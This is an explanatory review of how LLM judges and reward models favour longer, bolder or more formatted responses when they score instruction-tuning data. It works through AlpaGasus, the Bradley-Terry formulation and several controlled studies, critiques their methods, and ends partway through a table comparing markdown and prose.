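# Length and style bias in quality scores for instruction-tuning data

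## How instruction data are scored and selected

Instruction-tuning data are collections of requests paired with responses, which developers use to turn a general language model into an assistant. Because the collections are large and their examples vary in quality, developers often give each example a quality score, usually produced by another model. They then train only on the highest-scoring examples or give those examples more weight. The scores depend on a response's length, layout and tone as well as its content, so a developer who selects by score may be selecting for all of these.

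### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining on large amounts of general text makes it good at continuing documents, but not necessarily at answering questions. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a pretrained model asked "What is the capital of France?" may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, while an instruction-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

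Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training that teaches the model to answer. It pushes the model to reproduce the responses in a set of instruction-response examples, and often precedes a stage of reinforcement learning, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) notes. For an instruction $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the standard loss, which *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) averages over the whole dataset, is

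$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the correct next token after the instruction and the earlier part of the response. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss.

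Developers usually mask the instruction's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns how to respond and not how to ask, as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training. Every token of the response counts toward the loss, which has no term for truth or usefulness. The model is therefore trained to reproduce any wrong answers, needless closing paragraphs or bulleted lists in the responses. Before training, developers have to remove from the data anything they don't want the model to learn.

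Language models now write much of the instruction data, which introduces redundancy and noise. *T-SHIRT* (2025) gives this as a reason for selection, along with the success of LIMA, a model that performed well after training on only 1,000 hand-picked examples. Picking examples by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers use automatic scores instead.

It is less clear what the scores should measure. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, argue that the term "data quality" is often underspecified. They sort examples by a simple metric, split them into low, middle and high bins with about the same number of tokens, and train a model on each bin. Of the metrics they tested, the response ratio, which measures how much of an example is answer, best predicted a useful training set. Scoring may also matter less as the pool grows. Xia,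 Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, used two datasets of around a million examples to test several methods that need no outside model, and found that nearly all of them struggled to beat random selection by a significant margin.

### Three families of scorer

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade one response or to choose between two. It receives the instruction, the response and a written request for a grade, and a program extracts the number from the text it returns. The template in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) is typical. It sets out the task, describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, may include a reference answer, and asks for written feedback followed by an integer. The way the request is written can affect the grade. When Li and colleagues listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead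 of 1 up to 5, GPT-4o changed its grade for 23.6% of the 2,780 responses in one benchmark.

A reward model also takes an instruction and a response, but returns a bare number. Developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to a language model and training it on preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one that a person or a judge preferred. The link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ is

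$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reward model $r$ scores two responses to the same prompt $x$, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores gives the probability that the first is preferred. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the preferred response and $y_r$ the rejected one, which raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's.

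Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter here, because adding the same constant to all scores leaves every preference unchanged. The constant could even differ between instructions, since both responses in a pair answer the same instruction. This complicates data selection, where a developer compares the score of a recipe with the score of a proof, because the loss does not determine how those two scores should relate.

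The likelihood-based score is computed from the same probabilities as the SFT loss. A language model reads the instruction and the response without generating any text, and a formula turns the probabilities of the response's tokens into a number. One version described by Xia and colleagues is the cross-entropy of the example, with higher values taken as better. Another, Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), divides the model's average loss per token on the response with the instruction by its average loss without it. A ratio close to 1 means that the instruction hardly helped the model predict the response, and the method keeps the examples with the highest ratios. Likelihood-based scores can take little compute; one scorer among the baselines in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) runs on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They are also the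 scores furthest from what a reader would call quality, because both instructive and garbled responses can be hard to predict.

### From a score to a training set

Once examples have scores, a developer can keep every example at or above a threshold. The size of the training set then depends on how leniently the examples were scored. The developer can instead keep the $k$ highest-scoring examples, which fixes the size but lets the cut-off score vary. DataMaster, the system in *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026), uses an LLM judge to write a rubric for each task, favouring factual correctness for knowledge tasks and logical rigour for reasoning tasks, and finally keeps the $k$ examples with the highest total scores.

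The remaining option, quality-weighted fine-tuning, keeps every example and multiplies its loss by a weight derived from its score, so that higher-scored responses have more influence on the model's parameters. Filtering by a threshold is the special case in which every weight is one or zero.

### AlpaGasus, a worked case

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that many later methods copy or compete with. Chen, Li and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a Stanford dataset of 52,002 examples with responses generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Some of the responses were wrong or missing.

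Chen and colleagues sent each example to ChatGPT, which *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) specifies as GPT-3.5-Turbo. The prompt showed the instruction, any accompanying input and the response, and asked for a rating on one dimension, accuracy, from 0 (lowest) to 5 (highest). ChatGPT had to give the number on the first line and an explanation after it. Because a language model writes from left to right, the explanation cannot have affected the number and is weak evidence of the reason for the rating.

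One instruction in Alpaca is to compare commercial banks and investment banks. The response is a six-sentence paragraph on customers, services and regulation. The judge scored it 4.0, with the comment that it was mostly accurate and "could benefit from more detail". This was below the 4.5 threshold, so the example was removed. A one-line reply that the capital of France is Paris and not London scored 5.0 and was kept. Another instruction is to say whether a banana is animal or vegetable. The response, "Animal: No, it's a vegetable.", scored 2.0 and was removed because the judge's explanation wrongly gave the answer as "animal".

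The threshold of 4.5 kept 9,229 examples, under 18% of the Alpaca dataset. A threshold of 4.0 would have kept about 39,000. Because the judge scored in half-point steps, roughly 30,000 examples, more than half of the dataset, must have scored exactly 4.0. Selection for most of the dataset therefore depended on whether the judge gave a 4.0 or a 4.5, and a bias toward fuller answers could affect selection most at that boundary.

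The published ratings give some reason to suspect a length bias. Chen and colleagues also filtered Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples. One response defines a bicameral legislature in eight words as a body with two separate chambers. The judge, which was prompted to rate only accuracy, called the response accurate, concise and clear, gave it 4.0 and suggested adding information or examples. But it gave 5.0 to "George Washington" as the complete answer to a question about the first US president, and it gave 4.5 to an explanation of why the sky is blue, which it called somewhat lengthy. These few examples were chosen for an appendix, so they cannot show how often the judge rewards or penalizes length.

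By the standards of 2023, the filter was a good way to build a better assistant for less money. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's open model, on the selected examples. On four test sets, GPT-4 as judge rated its answers above those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. The filtered model also beat one trained on 9,000 random examples. When three people rated answers to 160 prompts, the filtered model won on 63, tied on 64 and lost on 33.

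GPT-4's grading prompt mentioned the "level of details", so the scorer and evaluator could have shared a preference for detail. But GPT-4 still rated the filtered model higher when a second prompt told it to disregard length. The filter kept only 85 of 718 coding examples, and the smaller model scored lower on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, when trained on the filtered data (38.8) than on the full dataset (40.9).

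Researchers still use the recipe of scoring examples with an LLM, although its original scorer, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is long obsolete. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* uses it as a baseline, with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer. Zhao and colleagues adapt it into a top-$k$ method that keeps the 1,000 best-scored examples, and compare it with selection by length alone.

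### What counts as a bias

The judge's request for more detail about banks may have reflected a bias towards length, or the response may have needed it. Distinguishing between these requires a definition of length bias based on more than which responses score well.

A quality score has a length bias if it changes when the length of a response changes and the useful content does not. It has a format bias if it changes when the layout changes (bold text, lists, headers) and the words do not. Both definitions are counterfactual: they compare a response with a version of itself that differs in one respect. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, write this as an average treatment effect, a quantity from causal statistics:

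$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

$R$ is the score, $X$ is the prompt, $Y(1)$ is a response with the attribute being studied, such as being long, and $Y(0)$ is the same response without that attribute. A dataset contains only one response from each pair, so researchers have to write the other.

It is hard to change a response's length or layout without also changing its content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates length bias with a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise for the heart, the muscles and stress. The lengthened version has 41 words, most of them padding, but it also mentions jogging, thirty minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, so a judge that prefers it might be responding to the added information. The paper's layout example, which presents three benefits first in a sentence and then in a numbered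 list, comes closer to keeping the words the same, though "improved mood" becomes "mood elevation".

A longer answer is sometimes better. If an editor adds the United States Congress, with its House and Senate, as an example to the eight-word definition of a bicameral legislature, the answer becomes more complete, and a higher score may be fair. If the editor instead adds a sentence on how important legislatures are and how many people wonder about them, that is padding, and a higher score for it is length bias. Many additions fall between the two, and whether they are useful depends on what the person wanted to know.

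The correlation between score and length does not show whether a scorer favours long answers. If the people who wrote a dataset gave long answers when they knew a lot and short ones when they knew little, a scorer unaffected by length would still give the long answers higher scores. Conversely, a scorer that favours length may show no correlation if the long answers in a pool mostly ramble.

Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a scorer that should not depend on length, a classifier that detects positive sentiment in film reviews. They resampled the reviews to increase the correlation between length and positive sentiment. Comparing the scores of long and short reviews then showed a growing apparent effect of length. In their own method, a language model rewrites each response to switch the attribute, in this case length, and then rewrites the result to switch it back. They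 compare the scores of the two rewrites so that side effects of rewriting, such as corrected typos, cancel out. Measured this way, the effect of length stayed near zero throughout.

When they tested real reward models, the simple comparison again gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite did, and they suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. That is a little too strong as a general claim, because the double rewrite cancels incidental changes only if the rewriter makes the same ones in both directions. A rewriter that adds new facts whenever it lengthens a text would violate that condition.

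Still, their warning applies to much current reporting. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and reward for three reward models on the RewardBench 2 test set, and labels them "length bias". The same figures could arise if the longer answers in that test set were better.

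## Why judges and reward models favour longer answers

Reward models learn from comparisons between answers, and in those comparisons the longer answer tends to win. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted the words in four collections of preference pairs:

| Dataset | Who chose | Pairs | Preferred answer (mean words) | Rejected answer (mean words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
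| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixed | 700,000 | 167.3 | 140.0 |
| LMSYS-Arena | People | 49,865 | 191.6 | 159.8 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 169,927 | 325.4 | 239.4 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,135 | 198.3 | 175.5 |

Preferred answers are 20% longer than rejected ones in LMSYS-Arena, where ordinary users voted on answers from two chatbots. They are 36% longer in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 favours longer answers more strongly than people do.

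The comparison is indirect, however, because the two datasets contain different answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that the GPT-4 reference answers in AlpacaEval average 363 words. A weak model that loses to GPT-4 therefore usually loses to a longer answer, whatever the reason for the loss.

GPT-4 also chose the winners in UltraFeedback, where the gap is only 13%. Zhang and colleagues think the instructions given to GPT-4 may explain this. It scored every answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average decided the label. The other datasets rely on a general preference. The explanation is plausible, but the smaller gap could also be due to the different mix of models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers.

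### How a reward model learns length

Nobody tells a reward model to value length. Its training reduces the Bradley-Terry loss, and any feature of a response that helps to predict the label will reduce that loss. Take a reward model whose only input is which of two responses is longer, and which gives the longer one a lead of $m$ points. If the longer response is the preferred one in a share $p$ of the pairs, the average loss is

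$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The loss is lowest at $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is above zero whenever $p$ is more than one half. Training therefore raises the scores of long responses even if the longer response wins only slightly more than half of the comparisons.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, made an early measurement of $p$. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (answers to open-ended questions, with human labels), 59.6% in Stack (technical answers, labelled by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic dialogues). Length predicts the label only weakly in all three datasets. With the RLCD figure, the best lead is 0.54 points, and the loss falls from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.658. With the WebGPT figure, the loss falls only to 0.687.

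The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained on these pairs depended on length far more than those figures suggest. They generated eight responses to each prompt, scored them and correlated the scores with length. The average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The WebGPT reward model agreed with the human label on 61.5% of test pairs, about six points more than always choosing the longer response.

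Reward models may favour longer answers partly because a small set of easy pairs, in which people preferred the longer response, had a disproportionate effect on their scores. During training, Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in each pair. For most pairs this difference stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. In the pairs that the model got confidently right, the preferred response was usually the longer one. Most of its confident mistakes were pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response.

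Singhal and colleagues also tested the cause by removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference. When they retrained on the balanced data, the correlation between score and length disappeared for WebGPT (−0.13) and Stack (−0.09), which is good evidence that the bias came from the labels. The WebGPT model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which shows how much it had depended on length. The Stack model still reached 61.9%, down from 70%, so it had learned something besides length.

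For RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. RLCD generates its preferred and rejected responses from differently worded prompts, one of which may ask for an unhelpful reply. The responses could differ in other ways that correlate with length, and a model that learns those differences would still score long responses higher.

Later reward models also favour detailed answers. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questions three ways (as it ordinarily would, concisely and in detail) and scored the answers with ten widely used reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. Averaged over the ten models, the scores were 1.16 for concise, 3.23 for ordinary and 4.09 for detailed answers.

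Hu and colleagues call this length bias, but a detailed answer usually contains more useful content than a concise one, so the result does not meet the definition given earlier. The increase from concise to ordinary answers was also more than twice as large as the increase from ordinary to detailed ones. The reward models may have penalised concise answers for what they left out, although a scorer that gave less and less credit for each extra word would produce the same pattern.

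### Early tests of LLM judges

An LLM judge is often a general assistant not trained separately for grading, so researchers cannot trace its preferences to a set of labels as Singhal and colleagues did. The preference data used to train it as an assistant are a likely source, but this is an inference. Researchers have mostly measured the bias by changing the answers and seeing how the verdicts change.

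*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes an early test, the "repetitive list" attack. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the new list in front of the old one, so that the answer made every point twice. The attack succeeded if a judge rated the repetitive answer better than the original. The results suggested that all the judges could be vulnerable, although GPT-4 resisted much better than the others. The same judges correctly declared a tie when two answers were identical.

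This test keeps the useful content fixed, as a test of length bias should. But it is small, and a repeated list is an obvious fault. A judge that detects the repetition might still give higher scores to well-written padding.

GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of the judge that had best resisted length bias, did favour longer text in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Language models argued for competing answers, and a judge decided between them. The researchers told the debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words and used the results to calculate Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The ratings rose with the word count. They ran the test because they could not tell whether their changes to the debates produced better arguments or only longer ones. Some of the advantage may have been fair, since a 300-word argument can contain more evidence than a 100-word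 one.

Even in 2023, judges did not always prefer longer answers. Singhal and colleagues had a fine-tuned model write eight responses to each prompt, kept the longest, and had simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compare it with the model's normal output. On RLCD prompts, the longest responses were about twice the normal length (117 tokens against 59) but won only 52% of comparisons. They won 48% on WebGPT and 57% on Stack, and only the Stack result differed significantly from an even split.

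### Length and information

These mixed results make more sense if judges respond to something that usually comes with length. Hu and colleagues propose that it is information. They start from the win rate of a model $m$ against a baseline $b$, which is the share of instructions $x$ on which the judge $e$ finds that the model's answer $z_m$ has higher quality than the baseline's answer $z_b$:

$$\text{WinRate}(m,b) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}\{Q_e(z_m \mid x) > Q_e(z_b \mid x)\}\big]$$

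They then assume that the quality $Q_e$ has two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

$D_e$ is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. $H_e$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which Hu and colleagues measure as conditional entropy. Entropy is higher when a text is more varied and less predictable, and in GPT-4's answers it rose with the word count. In this account, length affects the verdict mainly because longer answers contain more information.

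To test the account, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write new answers to the AlpacaEval instructions under various prompts. GPT-4 then compared each new answer with its own ordinary answer to the same instruction, so a win rate of 50% means the prompt made no difference.

The first set of prompts changed desirability while keeping information mass about the same. Biased, contradictory, illogical and toxic answers all had win rates well below 50%. Two of the other changes lengthened answers with blatant padding, and GPT-4 penalised both. Repeating the same answer three times in a row brought its win rate below 50%, and asking for long answers full of broad, unrelated details brought it much lower.

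The second set of prompts varied how much information GPT-4 was told to include. Its answers won 16.0% of comparisons against its ordinary answers when it was told to be brief and give only the most crucial points, and 65.8% when it was told to cover every relevant aspect.

People who judged the same kinds of answer had preferences similar to GPT-4's. They chose the concise answers in 10.8% of comparisons and the detailed ones in 61.6%. The difference between the detailed and concise win rates was 50.8 percentage points for people and 49.9 for GPT-4, so GPT-4 did not favour detail more than people did on this test. A developer who wants to predict human preferences would have little reason to correct GPT-4's preference for detail here. However, the people may also have had a length bias, which their agreement with GPT-4 cannot rule out.

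The equation is harder to defend than the experiments. It adds a probability to an entropy, which have no common scale, and the experiments show that both matter but not that their effects are additive. The prompt for detailed answers may also have raised the answers' desirability, since a thorough answer is less likely to omit something the judge requires.

Entropy is also a poor measure of useful content, because an irrelevant fact adds to it as much as a relevant one. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the instruction is to decide whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer with more than 500 words of reasoning, while people preferred a much shorter one. The long answer had more information mass, but the task didn't require the extra information. A judge with this length bias gives credit for information the reader didn't need, but it can still reject text that merely repeats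 itself.

### A controlled test with five judges

Separating padding from useful detail requires pairs that differ only in padding. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built two sets for this purpose and gave them to five judges.

The first set has 50 expansion pairs. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered a question and then wrote an expanded version, which was supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. The base answers average 64 words and the expanded ones 178, about 2.8 times as long. A judge could choose either answer or declare a tie, and the correct verdict was a tie. The verbosity score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. It runs from −1 to +1, and a positive score means the judge favours longer answers.

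The second set has 25 truncation pairs, each containing a full answer and the same answer cut off after roughly 40% of its length. The full answers average 485 words. In this set, the longer answer is more complete, so a good judge should choose it.

Soumik used several prompts. The simplest asked for a verdict with reasons, and another required step-by-step analysis before the verdict. A third combined this analysis with a rubric of five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning). With this prompt, Soumik ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed.

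| Judge | Verbosity score, simple prompt | Verbosity score, step-by-step prompt | Verbosity score, combined prompt | Truncation pairs judged correctly, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

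With the simple prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter ones. Soumik concludes that Llama and the Gemini models favour length regardless of quality, while GPT-4o and Claude are sensitive to quality.

The truncation pairs cannot support that conclusion, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would get every pair right, and so would a judge that chose only on completeness. The high scores rule out only a judge that ignores both length and completeness. Pairs with a good short answer and a bad long one would have separated the two explanations better.

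The sample is also small. A score of −0.12 on 50 pairs means that Claude chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one. For GPT-4o, the difference was two. A judge with no preference that never declared a tie would score between about −0.28 and +0.28 in 95% of such tests. Frequent ties would narrow this range. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well outside the ±0.28 range, but GPT-4o and Claude scored inside it, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers may be due to chance.

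In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept these pairs and counted whichever answer was longer as the long one. A judge that chose the longer answer in these pairs was choosing the original text over a shortened rewrite, so the pairs do not test for a preference for padding.

The paper, by a single independent researcher, is also inconsistent on this result. In its list of main claims, all five judges prefer concise answers, but in its abstract, results and discussion, three of them prefer longer ones. The claim about conciseness is probably left over from an earlier version. Soumik explains that the original calculation confused an answer's position with its length. The detailed figures use the corrected method, so they are the ones to rely on, though they would be more convincing if another group repeated the test.

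The effect of the prompts may matter more in practice than the ranking of the judges. Step-by-step analysis moved GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.26, and the combined prompt moved Claude from −0.12 to +0.14. Soumik suggests that the more elaborate prompts may lead a judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. The combined prompt also increased Claude's agreement with human preferences on a separate benchmark by 11.5 percentage points, so a prompt can improve a judge's overall accuracy and make it more favourable to length. No prompt reduced the verbosity score consistently across the judges. (The same judges also had strong preferences about markdown formatting, which the next section takes up.)

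### Scoring one answer at a time

Pairwise tests are only a partial guide to data selection, where the judge usually scores one response at a time, as ChatGPT did in AlpaGasus. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested single-response scoring with three general models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and three smaller open models that their developers had fine-tuned for judging.

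The study used 50 questions with answers that GPT-4o had already scored highly. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to add one of eleven features that might bias a judge, including verbosity. Each judge scored the original and altered answers from 1 to 10. Each judge's prompt included detailed criteria and an instruction to reason step by step before scoring.

Most judges scored the verbose answers slightly lower than the clean ones, contrary to the usual account of length bias. GPT-4o's average fell from 9.12 for clean answers to 8.78 for verbose ones, and to 4.00 for answers with a factual error.

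Gao and colleagues kept a verbose rewrite only if GPT-4o gave it at least 9, and otherwise sent it back for improvement. This should have favoured the verbose answers, at least with GPT-4o as the judge, so their lower scores are more persuasive. However, the clean answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, so a judge could add less than one point for extra length. A test with mediocre answers might have come out differently.

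Gao and colleagues found that judges given a detailed rubric did not reward verbosity. They credit the rubric, which emphasises correctness and relevance. They also had a minimal prompt that asked only for a score from 1 to 10, but they report verbosity scores only for the detailed rubric, so it is unclear whether the same judges would have rewarded verbosity without the rubric.

### Which judges show the bias

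The clearest evidence that judges differ comes from a much larger set of answers. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a collection where researchers choose between two AI-written answers to a scientific question. Four open models judged the same pairs in both orders: Llama 3.3-70B, Gemma3-27B, Qwen3-30B and Skywork-Critic-70B.

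Hou and colleagues used a regression, rather than rewriting answers, to estimate how each feature of an answer was related to its chance of winning. Besides length, the regression included the number, variety and age of the citations and how much of the content was absent from the other answer. It also accounted for differences between the models that wrote the answers. The estimate for length is therefore closer to length bias than a plain correlation would be, but Hou and colleagues stress that it is not a causal effect.

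On these questions, three of the judges favoured longer answers. An increase of one standard deviation in relative length was associated with a rise in the chance of winning of 10.1 percentage points for Llama, 11.1 for Gemma and 9.4 for Qwen. The estimates for Skywork (−0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to +1.4) and for the researchers who voted (−1.2) were indistinguishable from zero.

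On a second dataset, ResearchQA, however, people favoured longer answers by 21.4 points, more than any of the judges did. Llama, Gemma and Qwen again favoured longer answers, by 9.1, 11.2 and 5.9 points, and Skywork again showed no significant effect. ResearchQA has only 169 usable comparisons, with votes from annotators with PhD-level training. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in the annotators, the way the votes were collected and the answers themselves may explain the change. If human votes are the standard, a judge with the same preference for length can therefore seem to favour it too much on one dataset and too little on another.

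Skywork was the only one of the four that its developers had trained specifically to judge, and Hou and colleagues suggest this may be why it showed no length bias. Such training cannot be enough, since Singhal and colleagues' reward models were also trained to judge and learned a strong preference for length. The preference data probably matter more. Skywork also strongly penalised answers with more citations, by 12.8 points per standard deviation on SciArena. If longer answers tend to have more citations, Skywork could still score them lower overall, even without penalising length itself.

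The most consistent evidence of length bias is for Llama 3.3-70B, which favoured longer answers in Soumik's constructed pairs under all three prompts and in both of Hou and colleagues' datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro also favoured longer answers under every prompt in Soumik's table, but that is one small test. GPT-4o's preference depended on the task and the prompt. It was near neutral when comparing two answers with a simple prompt, favoured longer answers when it had to reason first, and slightly penalised verbosity when scoring single answers against a detailed rubric. Claude Sonnet 4 changed in the same direction as GPT-4o between the first two prompts, by amounts that could be noise.

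Telling a judge to ignore length seems to do little. When Hou and colleagues added such an instruction on SciArena, each of the four judges gave the same verdict as before in at least 97% of cases. The instruction may have reduced the length effect somewhat, but it probably did not remove it.

The newest general models in these tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and Soumik ran the five judges between April and June of that year. The preference for length varies between models and can change with the wording of the prompt, so a developer who scores instruction data with a newer judge would have to test it with the actual scoring prompt, on answers similar in quality to those in the dataset.

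## Preferences for formatting and confident tone

Format bias is easier to isolate than length bias because lengthening an answer means adding new content, while removing bold text leaves every word in place. To test for format bias, researchers remove a pattern, such as bold text, from a response and have a judge or reward model choose between the two versions. If the pattern makes no difference, the version that has it should win about half the time.

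### Removing one pattern at a time

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on six patterns. Small open chat models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 answered prompts from LMSYS-Arena. The researchers then selected answers that contained a pattern and deleted it, until they had 200 pairs for each pattern. Some judges can declare a tie, so the win rate gives half of every tie to each version:

$$\text{WinRate} = W + \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

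Here $W$ is the share of pairs in which the version with the pattern wins, and $T$ is the share of ties. The table gives the win rates in per cent. An agreeable opening is a phrase such as "Sure, here are five countries".

| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Agreeable opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
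| Skywork-Critic 8B (LLM judge trained for judging) | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured all six patterns. It chose the bold version in 80% of pairs, declared a tie in 19% and chose the plain version in 1%. Its result for lists is less certain, because the win rate Zhang and colleagues report (75.75%) does not match their breakdown of 44.5% wins, 53% ties and 2.5% losses, which gives 71.0%. Either figure shows a preference for lists, but by that breakdown more than half of the pairs were ties.

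Skywork-Critic 8B had an even stronger preference for bold text. The larger Skywork judge showed no length bias in the regression by Hou and colleagues, so a lack of length bias in one model does not guarantee that a related model has no formatting bias.

All three reward models usually scored the version with bold text higher and the version with exclamation marks lower, but their results differed on the other four patterns. With 200 pairs and no ties, a scorer with no preference would choose the version with the pattern about 43% to 57% of the time in 95% of such tests. ArmoRM is within that range for lists and emojis. Zhang and colleagues credit its design, which scores several attributes of a response, with reducing format bias. But it chose the version with a link in only 27% of pairs and the version with an agreeable opening in 28.5%, so it still has a format bias against both patterns.

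FsfairX favoured every pattern except emojis and exclamation marks. Zhang and colleagues point out that this matches the counts in its training data, RLHFlow-Preference, which suggests that reward models learn to favour formatting from preference pairs, just as they learn to favour length. OffsetBias is FsfairX retrained on data meant to remove several other biases. The retraining reduced its preference for bold text from 95.5% to 77.5% but raised its preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%.

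A win rate measures how consistently a scorer favours a pattern, but not by how much. A reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, so a lead of a thousandth of a point counts as a full win. ArmoRM's 98% win rate for bold text could therefore reflect only a tiny bonus. A developer who ranks a dataset by reward needs to know how large the bonus is compared with the usual spread of scores.

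The test keeps the content the same when it varies bold text, but this is less clear for some other patterns. Deleting a link removes a source the reader could have checked, and an emoji can set the tone of a social media post. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's preference for links could therefore be justified, although a small chat model may well have invented the URL.

Formatting can also outweigh small differences in content. In one example, two answers calculate the same length for a building's shadow. GPT-4 preferred answer B, which Zhang and colleagues consider slightly more rigorous. After they put answer A's key terms in bold, GPT-4 preferred A. They chose this example to illustrate the effect and do not say how often such reversals happen.

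Developers often compare reward models on RewardBench, a set of test pairs with known winners. The benchmark would hardly reveal a preference for bold text, because in each of its four categories, fewer than 2% of the pairs have bold text in only one answer. A reward model could therefore score well and still give bold text a large bonus.

### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik tested a whole layout style instead of single patterns. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers, each giving the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation that chatbots use for headings, bold text, lists and code blocks. The markdown version always came first, so Soumik added a copy of each pair in the reverse order and averaged the results. The style score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose. A score of $b$ corresponds to a win rate of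 $(1+b)/2$ under Zhang and colleagues' definition of win rate.

| Judge | Style score | Equivalent win rate | Maths questions | Coding questions | Creative writing | Markdown chosen in 30 pairs also shown to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 88% | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 86% | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 84% | +1.00 | +0.90 | 0.00 | 83% |
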